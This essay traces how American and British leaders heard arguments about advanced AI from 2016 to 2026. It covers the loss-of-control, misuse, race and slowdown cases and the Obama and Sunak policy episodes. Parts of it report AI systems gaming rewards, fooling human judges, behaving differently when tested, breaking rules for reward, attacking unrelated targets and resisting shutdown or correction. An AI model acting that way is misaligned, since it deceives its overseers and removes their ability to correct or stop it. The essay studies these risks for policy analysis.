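# How governments hear arguments about advanced AI: presidents, ministers and their advisers, 2016 to 2026

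## The arguments, the officials and the routes between them

A strategic argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about where the technology is heading and what a state should therefore do. Since about 2016, scientists, chief executives, investors and political advisers have put such arguments to the governments of the United States, Britain and China. They have mostly addressed the executive branch, which carries out policy and includes the head of government, ministers, their advisers and the agencies below them. These officials can often act without a new law. For example, a president can order agencies to test AI models, and a commerce department can refuse a licence to export chips.

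Many of the arguments concern AI more capable than anything available when officials first heard them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, although definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across most fields. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Researchers disagree about how close AGI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved earlier, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived.

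### Four arguments

The argument about loss of control begins with how AI models are trained. Developers use data and feedback instead of writing out a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what goals it will act on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, describes two ways training can go wrong. A developer may reward a stand-in for what it wants. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from sound examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

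The next premise is that having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to gather power and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues stress that it would need neither malice nor consciousness to do so. The argument also requires that someone deploys the system where it can do harm, for example with access to cloud computers or an electricity grid, and that its overseers miss the problem. They plausibly could, because recent models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during one. If all of this holds, people may lose the ability to correct or stop the system, and governments should demand evidence of control before companies go further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a passive loss of control, in which people cede control to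 AI systems that never tried to take it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. But its evidence predates December 2025, and Rendall and colleagues point to investigations in the summer of 2026 of AI agents that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. Those incidents support the premise about wrong goals but are weaker evidence that a system could hold out against determined people. Experts are split. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

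Catastrophic misuse is easier to explain to a minister, because people cause the harm. Some attacks are rare mainly because few people know how to carry them out, and AI models supply know-how. If enough people want to do such harm, and safeguards and defences lag, each more capable model raises the chance of a disaster. In that case, a government should test models for dangerous abilities before their public release. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, covers AI that automates the search for software flaws and AI that helps non-experts make existing chemical or biological weapons.

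The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools, so the net effect is uncertain. On biology, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays a warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the skill needed for misuse. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. It is unclear how far the need for materials still holds such people back, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

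Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reduce the race argument to two assumptions: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean for it. On these assumptions, no state can let a rival build it first, so each must try to do so itself. The first assumption requires a very fast jump in capability, since a gradual rise would let other states keep up. It also requires the system to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the losing state could still threaten to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made the case in these terms in 2024. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

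Officials who talk of a race often mean something looser than a race to superintelligence. In late 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, a view that does not require belief in superintelligence. Both versions assume that the rival is racing too, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Fearon also doubts the military premise, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

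The case for slowing down is that if AI's abilities grow faster than the means of understanding and controlling them, delay is useful, provided that researchers can use the extra time and competitors do not pull ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for acting now: AI is playing a growing part in building its own successors, and a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He considers today's models good material for such research and thinks even a year or two more could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states a further premise, that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices.

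"Slowing down" covers very different requests. Amodei wants companies to admit outside evaluators, then to agree common limits within democracies, then to seek terms with authoritarian governments. He says this does not mean halting progress. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Officials weighing either request face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench bad rules, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

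### Where racing and slowing down part ways

Somebody who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology has little reason either to race for superintelligence or to stop it. The arguments for racing and for stopping both assume that AI will become enormously powerful fairly soon. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the premises for racing must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would defeat every other army, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If it could overpower a great power's forces, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Whoever commanded it at home would hold more power than a democracy's checks could contain. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely loss of control is.

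*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the dispute as a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Uncontrolled superintelligence harms each state by an amount *C*, which can be larger than 1. In the model, a pause removes the risk of catastrophe, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk, a figure the paper derives from surveys of researchers.

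A simpler case than theirs shows how the numbers work. Take two equally capable states and let the winner take everything, so that *W* = 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of an eventual safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, suppose the racer always gets there first. It can expect

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*.

That exceeds 0.5 only while *C* is below about 2.3. Below this value, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does, although both would do better by pausing together. Above it, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, but would still race if the other raced, since pausing alone would give up the prize and leave the danger in place. Katzke and Futerman call this second situation a trust dilemma. Verification and diplomacy can help in this case by giving each state reason to believe the other will pause.

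The full model adds a head start for one side and uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. A high enough *C* can then make pausing the better choice even if the rival races. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of the seven authors list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reply that an American pause would give China a large advantage, because they expect China to race whatever America does.

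Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the *C* they perceive. An adviser who persuades a president to take loss of control seriously therefore changes the strategic game, even if the technology stays the same. An official may also hear both arguments from the same person. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Amodei, on military superiority for democracies, as an example of race reasoning. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, a later essay urges democracies to outpace autocracies but also to move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, so a listener can take away whichever part suits them.

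### Who advises and who decides

In most governments, the people who have time to study these arguments lack the power to act on them. The table shows the usual division of labour in Washington and London.

| Office | Work | Legal power bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Sets priorities, appoints ministers, settles disputes between departments | A US president can issue orders that bind agencies, within existing law; a British prime minister works mainly through ministers and Parliament |
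| Chief of staff | Manages the leader's time, papers and visitors | None |
| National security council and its staff | Bring defence, foreign and intelligence departments to a common position | None of their own |
| Science office: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); Britain's Government Office for Science | Advise the leader and other departments | Very little |
| Finance ministry | Britain's Treasury controls departments' spending; the US Treasury leads the screening of foreign investment | Considerable |
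| Commerce or business ministry | Grants or refuses export licences | Considerable |
| Testing institute: CAISI, in the US Commerce Department; Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Examines frontier models for dangerous abilities | Its findings bind nobody until a minister or leader acts on them |

Export controls require government permission to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. They matter especially here because they already exist in law, and a commerce department can extend them to a new kind of chip or software far faster than a legislature can write a statute on AI.

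OSTP can draft, convene and brief in support of an argument it accepts, but the argument becomes a rule only when a department with legal authority adopts it or the president orders it. The chief of staff, also listed in the table, has more influence than it may seem, because whoever controls a leader's visitors and reading controls which arguments the leader hears. In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, and the State Council (the cabinet) and its ministries turn it into rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which has both party and state roles, supervises AI services offered to the public.

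### The routes in

A channel is the route by which an argument reaches an official. Seven recur:

- Company chiefs: heads of AI firms who see leaders in person and can promise cooperation or investment.
- Appointed staff and fellowships: people who take a government post with a view of AI already formed, sometimes with an outside funder paying the salary.
- Published texts: essays, open letters and reports that officials read or hear about from aides.
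- Government testing: results that a state institute obtains by trying out a model itself.
- Incidents: accidents, attacks or startling demonstrations that force the subject onto the agenda.
- Investors and friends: donors, financiers and acquaintances who reach a leader outside official hours and official records.
- Foreign counterparts: other governments, summits, and Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially and brief their governments afterwards.

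The same argument carries different weight depending on how it reaches an official. Company chiefs know the most about unreleased models and have the most to gain from how a government responds. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was leading the market and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that the whole industry slow down. The concern may be genuine, and a motive does not make an argument wrong, but an official who cannot check the technical claims has to rely on the speaker's honesty. Government testing exists partly to reduce that reliance, but it does so imperfectly, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks in the world.

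Texts and foreign contacts leave better records, but they are poor evidence of persuasion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei tells policymakers that AI is moving much faster than political institutions, but the essay's publication does not show that a minister read it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a statement from the April 2026 London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. The citation shows that the statement reached a policy document, not that it influenced an official's decision.

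### Three accounts of how ideas become policy

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, is mainly about timing. It describes policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that an event as small as a new judge's appointment can set the political stream moving. Occasionally the streams meet in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. A crisis may open the window, and so may a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time and reputation into getting an idea adopted and waits for the moment to press it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as one for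 conditions of ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way, a description that fits AI well.

If Kingdon is right, decisions about AI should cluster after shocks and changes of government, and leaders should adopt measures that somebody had already drafted. The same argument made in a quiet year should have no effect. If a government took a large step without a preceding shock, election or change of mood, that would be evidence against Kingdon. But some crisis precedes almost any decision, so the framework can fit too easily, and a serious test has to establish when the shock occurred and when the measure was drafted. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply the framework superficially, without connecting its concepts to empirical results.

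Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, focuses more on who gets consulted. Officials facing a problem they do not understand turn to an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical purpose. In one of the cases, the ozone layer, officials could not work out their country's interest until atmospheric scientists had explained the danger. Officials often turn to experts only in a crisis, and a leader may consult them just to justify a decision already made or to have somebody to share the blame.

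If Haas is right, AI policy should follow the causal beliefs of an identifiable network of experts, and governments where its members hold posts should behave differently from those where they do not. The network's influence should be strongest on technical matters about which the experts agree, and should fade as a subject becomes high politics. One study that Haas introduces, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from political conflict. AI is an awkward case because its specialists disagree about the most important question, how likely loss of control is. Company chiefs also fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community badly. He expects members of such a community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermines their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking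 Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that later research looked too narrowly at groups of scientists. A test on AI should therefore also look at lawyers, security officials and policy staff.

The third account describes a more gradual influence. Carol Weiss, who studied how American officials use research, argued in 1977 that they use it less to find solutions "than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted by Conaway). Weiss called this enlightenment. Ideas seep into officials' thinking over years, often without a traceable source, and change what they see as a problem. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, contrast this with the textbook picture, in which a decision-maker has a question, looks up the research, weighs it and applies it. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) lists enlightenment as one of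 seven meanings of "using" research. Two others are using it as ammunition for a position already held and using it as an excuse for delay.

For AI, Weiss's account predicts that vocabulary will change before policy does. Officials would start to speak of frontier models or loss of control years before any rule mentions them, and would struggle to say where they picked the ideas up. A report that its readers set aside may still shape what they do in a later job. If a single meeting or essay suddenly persuaded an official with no earlier exposure to the argument, that would be hard to reconcile with this account. But slow influence is nearly impossible to disprove, because an official who ignores an argument today might still act on it in ten years.

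### How to judge a claim of influence

If a company chief meets a president on Monday and the president signs an order on Friday, the meeting may have influenced the order, but the timing alone does not prove it. If staff had already been circulating a draft for two months, the meeting cannot have produced the idea, although it may have hastened the signature or changed a clause. The first step is therefore to establish the dates, including that of the earliest draft.

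Documents come next. A briefing paper, an email or successive versions of a text can show that an official received an argument and that something changed afterwards. Shared wording is weak evidence if the phrase is as common as "responsible innovation", but good evidence if it is distinctive, such as an unusual numerical threshold that appears first in an outside paper and then in a regulation.

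Testimony is more reliable when the witness is named, was present and has nothing to gain from the story. Few witnesses meet all three conditions. Advocates and their funders have reason to exaggerate their access, and opponents of a policy may exaggerate that access too, to portray a government as captured. Officials tend to remember reaching their own conclusions. Anonymous accounts can be true and are sometimes the only ones available, but two of them in different newspapers may come from the same source.

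The hardest part is working out what would probably have happened anyway. Haas recommends tracing a network's beliefs and activities, identifying credible alternatives that its influence ruled out, and then trying other explanations for the same decision. Commercial pressure, a rival's move or an approaching election may explain the decision without any persuasion. Advisers may also have influenced only part of a decision. A government might have created a testing body anyway but given it a different task if other people had been advising it. The best available check is to compare two governments that faced the same event but heard from different people. If they acted differently, that is stronger evidence of influence than either government's own account.

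## The Obama White House, 2016: long-term risk considered and set aside

In October 2016 the White House published a report on AI that considered whether machines might one day escape human control, and concluded that the possibility should barely affect current policy. No crisis had prompted the discussion. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had also asked the public for its views and published the responses, so readers can see who argued what more easily than usual.

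### How the idea arrived

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument about loss of control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and in July it released another against autonomous weapons. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed both.

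Musk says he also took the argument to the president. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by his biographer (Isaacson, 2023), reports that Barack Obama met him alone in May 2015, and that Musk explained the danger and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk recalls, but he realised that the president was not going to do anything about it. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (Mollman, 2023) has the same claim from Musk but mentions a dinner in February 2015, so the date is uncertain. *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI* (Kastle FM) reports that Musk told the story again to a federal jury, when he wanted the jurors to believe that he was serious about AI safety. All three accounts rely on Musk's word, and he has an interest in the story. Obama gave some corroboration in 2016, when he said that "all of us" had spoken to people like Musk about superintelligent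 machines.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who ran the White House initiative as deputy chief technology officer, remembers its origin differently. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he gives three motives: the attention AI was getting from companies such as Google and IBM, laboratory advances in tasks such as image recognition, and public warnings from Hawking, Musk and others about losing control. He describes the warnings as an idea "in the air" and mentions no meeting. About a year passed between Musk's visit and the first announcement. The visit may have helped, but Felten's account is closer to what Weiss called enlightenment.

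### Five workshops and 161 replies

Felten announced four public workshops in May 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported, and OSTP later added a fifth. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops, which were held in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C., between late May and early July. The Pittsburgh workshop dealt with safety and control, and its speakers included Dario Amodei, then a young researcher. He and five colleagues had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot to show how AI systems can go wrong. For example, if the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it may cover up the mess or switch off its own vision.

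The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited replies of up to 2,000 words on eleven topics, including safety and control. Felten and Lyons (2016) released all 161 replies that September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under control, sent in its own replies and collected extracts from other replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

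The respondents disagreed sharply about superintelligence. Bostrom's institute named four research problems ready for funding, including how to stop a learning system from resisting human interference. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that researchers feared machines that would pursue badly chosen goals too well, and did not expect machines to wake up and rebel as in films. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American professional society, replied that most researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's picture. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is, but a respondent from the aircraft maker Boeing saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in AGI.

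AAAI and Soares were much closer on policy. AAAI wanted the government to fund safety research and consider limits on the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings. Soares advised against broad regulation and asked for research and for incentives that would make developers cooperate across companies and countries instead of racing. So an official who took the worry entirely seriously would have found little in MIRI's advice that called for a new law.

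### What the report concluded

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. OSTP's director manages the council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Its technology committee agreed with what it saw as the consensus of private-sector experts that "General AI", its usual name for AGI, was at least decades away. The covering letter called the arrival of General AI within 20 years "very unlikely". The committee noted that researchers had made little progress in decades of trying to broaden narrow systems. It also cited the field's history of overoptimism. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40 years.

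The council's own evidence was less settled than this. Expert estimates in a footnote range from 2030 to centuries away. The report also cites a survey, co-written by Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with arrival by 2036 being very unlikely, though the council called these predictions highly uncertain.

The committee judged that concern about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were sound. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities. It considered some attention to harmful superintelligence prudent, but did not think the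 concern should be the main driver of policy.

The report makes 23 recommendations, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | What the council recommended |
|---|---|
| Public benefit | Institutions should look for socially useful applications; agencies should release training data, learn to use AI themselves and share good practice |
| Regulation | Agencies should bring senior technical experts into rule-making and recruit through staff exchanges |
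| Transport | Share safety data, automate air traffic management, keep adapting the rules for automated vehicles and drones |
| Monitoring | The council's AI subcommittee should report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones; the government should watch progress abroad; companies should say whether milestones are near |
| Research and jobs | Give priority to basic and long-term research; study the supply of AI workers; report on automation and jobs by the end of the year |
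| Fairness and safety | Agencies should check systems that help decide about individuals, including systems they fund through grants; universities should teach ethics; professionals should build a mature field of AI safety engineering |
| Security and foreign relations | Draw up a strategy for international engagement and deepen cooperation; plan for AI's effects on cybersecurity; finish a single policy on autonomous weapons |

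The milestones were meant to show that general AI might be approaching. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds: a single system that handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, a single method that replaces several older ones, and success at transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another.

The report shows some outside influence. The council quoted the cleaning-robot problems at length, so Amodei's paper had reached the people drafting the report. AAAI had asked for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and the phrase reappears in a recommendation, although it may have come from the Pittsburgh workshop. The researchers who worried about advanced AI had the most influence when they described a problem that an engineer could study on an existing machine. Bostrom's argument had less influence. The passage on superintelligence mentions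 science fiction and statements by industry leaders, but leaves out the reasoning about wrong goals that Soares had tried to explain.

This outcome fits Haas's account of expert influence fairly well. Officials faced a technical question, consulted the recognised experts, and adopted their majority view on timing.

### The president's version

Obama was guest-editing an issue of *Wired* that autumn, and MIT News reports that he chose Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. In Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, Ito says they had first talked about AI at a long lunch in October 2015, arranged partly because the president's former chef recommended him. They recorded the *Wired* conversation in August 2016, and the magazine published it on the day the report came out.

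In an exchange reproduced by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the interviewer asked Obama about the warnings from Musk and Bostrom. Obama answered with what he called a more immediate concern, that somebody could build an algorithm to maximise stock exchange profits and bring down the market, or tell another algorithm to obtain the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and asked it to worry about hostile groups and states breaking into systems. He also ranked employment higher, saying in Futurism's *Obama*, an account of the same interview, that people are worrying about their jobs, not about runaway superintelligence.

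Obama put deliberate misuse ahead of loss of control, and he saw dealing with misuse as an extension of existing cybersecurity work. On the longer term, he followed the committee. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he said there was "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it came in three decades or five, "if ever", he thought "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. Ito mentioned that a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them.

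Obama joked that you just need somebody close to the power cord. But a system might resist being unplugged, a problem Bostrom's institute had raised with OSTP that summer when it asked for research on systems that resist interference. It would be unfair to treat a joke as Obama's considered view, but nobody in the published exchange mentioned the problem. He has since moved towards regulation. The Obama Foundation quotes him calling AI "a very disruptive technology", even more so than social media, and reports that he sees a need for rules.

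### Does a distant date justify waiting?

The case for setting the long-term concern aside, as the committee and the president made it, comes to this:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the meantime, the right policies are nearly the same whether or not the fears are sound.
3. Those policies also build the capacity to deal with later risks.
4. If general AI does approach, the government will notice in time to do more.

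The last step is mostly implicit, but the recommendations on milestones depend on it, and so does Obama's confidence in the grandchildren.

There are good arguments for this approach. If the right policies are the same either way, officials don't need to settle when superintelligence will arrive, which nobody could tell them. The committee cited a review which found that technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. Rules written in 2016 would also have covered the wrong machines, since researchers saw no clear path to general AI and could not have said what to regulate. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that models were still too weak to learn much from, applies even more strongly to 2016. MIRI, which had good reason to complain, called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI reasonable. The approach has also lasted. Dean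 Ball, the lead writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that governments should prefer "robust" measures that they are unlikely to regret whatever happens.

But distance in time matters less than it seems to. Suppose the safety methods and institutions that general AI would require take *L* years to develop. Waiting for milestones to signal its approach is safe only if they give at least *L* years of warning, however far off general AI is. A government that does not trust its warning system has to start *L* years before the earliest date it takes seriously. The council reported that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods also take 15 years, work has to begin by 2025 for general AI in 2040, and by 2015 for general AI in 2030, the earliest estimate in the council's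 footnote. On those figures, the date justified starting with low-cost measures but not delaying them.

The council did recommend modest measures, but they can fairly be criticised on two points. First, the monitoring was weak. Companies "should" keep the government informed, but nothing obliged them to, even though the council foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive. In 2023 Joe Biden's administration tried to make such reporting mandatory by executive order. Second, no one said what the government should do once a milestone had passed. The council's example of transfer learning was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry. By the early 2020s single language models could do all of this, but none of the recommendations called for any action when that happened.

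The claim that the right policies are the same either way is also too strong. The companion research plan, published through NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, called the lack of methods for ensuring safety "a critical gap". It also listed general-purpose AI among the areas deserving long-term federal research. Someone who expected general AI to be dangerous would at least want the safety work to come first, and might not want the government to fund general-purpose AI research at all. They would also have pushed for the incentives Soares proposed to prevent a race, for which the council's general call for international cooperation was a weak substitute.

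Critics at the time mostly attacked the forecast. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the council for relaying a comparison between AI and mobile computing, and guessed that its staff knew better but did not want to alarm the public. Felten later ranked AI with the internet and mobile computing, which suggests that the staff meant what they wrote. Musk made a more practical objection in July 2017 when, according to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, he told American state governors that AI needs regulation before the harm occurs, because reacting afterwards would be too late. That is a good argument against waiting for an accident, but it does not show which rule the White House should have written in 2016, and the council was probably right not to write one.

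### After January 2017

Most people in Felten's office had come to government for a couple of years, and by April 2017 he was back at Princeton. His reports were no longer on the main White House website, but a new administration normally moves its predecessor's pages to an archive.

The research plan remained in use after Obama left office. In September 2018, under Donald Trump, NITRD published its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) on behalf of a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, asking the public whether the plan needed revising and how. Trump's officials thus took the Obama plan, including its priorities for safety research, as their starting point. The milestone reports were more vulnerable because they depended on a subcommittee that had lost Felten, its co-chair, and on senior officials who wanted to read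 them. It is unclear whether anyone kept writing them.

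## The British government, 2021 to 2026: a prime minister takes up extinction risk

In the *National AI Strategy* (2021), British ministers promised to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, so the promise was about loss of control. It went a little further than the position of Obama's advisers, who had decided five years earlier that superintelligence should barely affect policy.

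Most of the strategy concerns skills, investment and exports, and the passage on AGI quickly turns to dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. But to act on the promise, ministers told the Office for AI, the unit in charge of the strategy, to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government, including how much technical expertise the state had. They also planned to have officials watching for future AI safety problems within six months, and to consult defence staff and leading researchers about preventing catastrophes. Much of this resembles the monitoring that Obama's committee had recommended.

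It is unclear who inside government wanted the sentence. Ministers credited the AI Council, a group of advisers from industry, universities and the public sector, with a central role in the strategy as a whole. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020, had written about AGI safety on his blog in 2019. He is an obvious candidate for having brought the subject into Downing Street, but he left ten months before the strategy was published, and his interest in the subject does not show that he influenced the wording.

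The promise had little effect on the government's next big document, a March 2023 white paper on regulating AI (UK government, 2023). White papers set out plans that may lead to legislation. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote about better public services, good jobs and becoming a "science and technology superpower by 2030". Existing regulators would apply five broad principles in their own fields, and there would be no new AI law for the time being. The paper raised extinction once, saying that a central team would watch for risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from AGI. In its response, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge called this encouraging.

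So some officials knew the terms at least eighteen months before a prime minister used them. Weiss's account of slow influence predicts this delay, but it does not explain why the government then took up the subject so quickly.

### Ten weeks in 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the white paper, and the more capable GPT-4 two weeks before it. On 13 April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*, published an essay in the *Financial Times* asking companies to slow the race towards AGI. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that such a system could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". He wanted companies to spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue intended goals, and to accept some government oversight. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many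 people worried about advanced AI write, thought the newspaper's paywall was not a bad thing because it would give the essay a smaller and more elite readership.

On 24 April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose first purpose was to help Britain build and use large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. A month later, on 24 May, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three men agreed to work with the Taskforce, which now aimed both to improve public services and to advance AI safety.

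On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* reports that the statement called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did all three company heads who had just met Sunak. He replied that the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

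The extinction statement cannot have introduced Sunak to the idea, because he had put his name to the phrase "existential threats" six days earlier. The meeting is more likely to have done so, but the joint statement does not record who raised the subject, and his own government's white paper had already mentioned existential risk. The extinction statement probably made the worry safer to repeat, because a politician who would have sounded eccentric speaking of extinction in April could point to a list of eminent scientists in June.

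There is a stronger case that Hogarth's essay influenced the government, because on 18 June it made him chair of the Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister. There is no evidence, however, that Sunak read the essay. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and he agreed to sell his holdings in those that built foundation models.

Other people close to Sunak did much of the organising. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chaired ARIA, the state's agency for high-risk research, advised on setting up the Taskforce. He then prepared an international summit as Sunak's representative, working with the diplomat Jonathan Black. Henry de Zoete advised on AI from Number 10, the prime minister's office. Ollie Ilott, who had run Sunak's private office for domestic affairs, became director of the Taskforce. All of them could reach the prime minister without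 going through a department, which helps explain how the Taskforce, whose purpose was mainly economic in April, had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, concerned with safety, by September.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, said in its evidence to the white paper consultation that a lot had happened since March. Its submission to the science department, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, lists heightened concern about risks to society as one of the developments. The consultation closed less than three months after the white paper came out.

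Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits this episode. ChatGPT drew attention to a problem, the Taskforce was ready and had money, and Hogarth was willing to press the case. National prestige also played a part. The joint statement of 24 May describes Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion", and after leaving the European Union the country had few other occasions to bring Washington, Beijing and the largest technology companies together. Sunak may have been sincere about the danger and still have chosen a summit partly for prestige.

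### Bletchley and the institute

Sunak said at the Royal Society on 26 October that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of it completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He would not rush to regulate, he said, because a government could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not understand. But he did not want companies to be left to judge the safety of their own models, so he would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new ones. The argument had changed Sunak's view of the risks much more than his view of what to do about them. Hogarth had asked companies in his essay to slow down, whereas Sunak proposed to find out what they were building.

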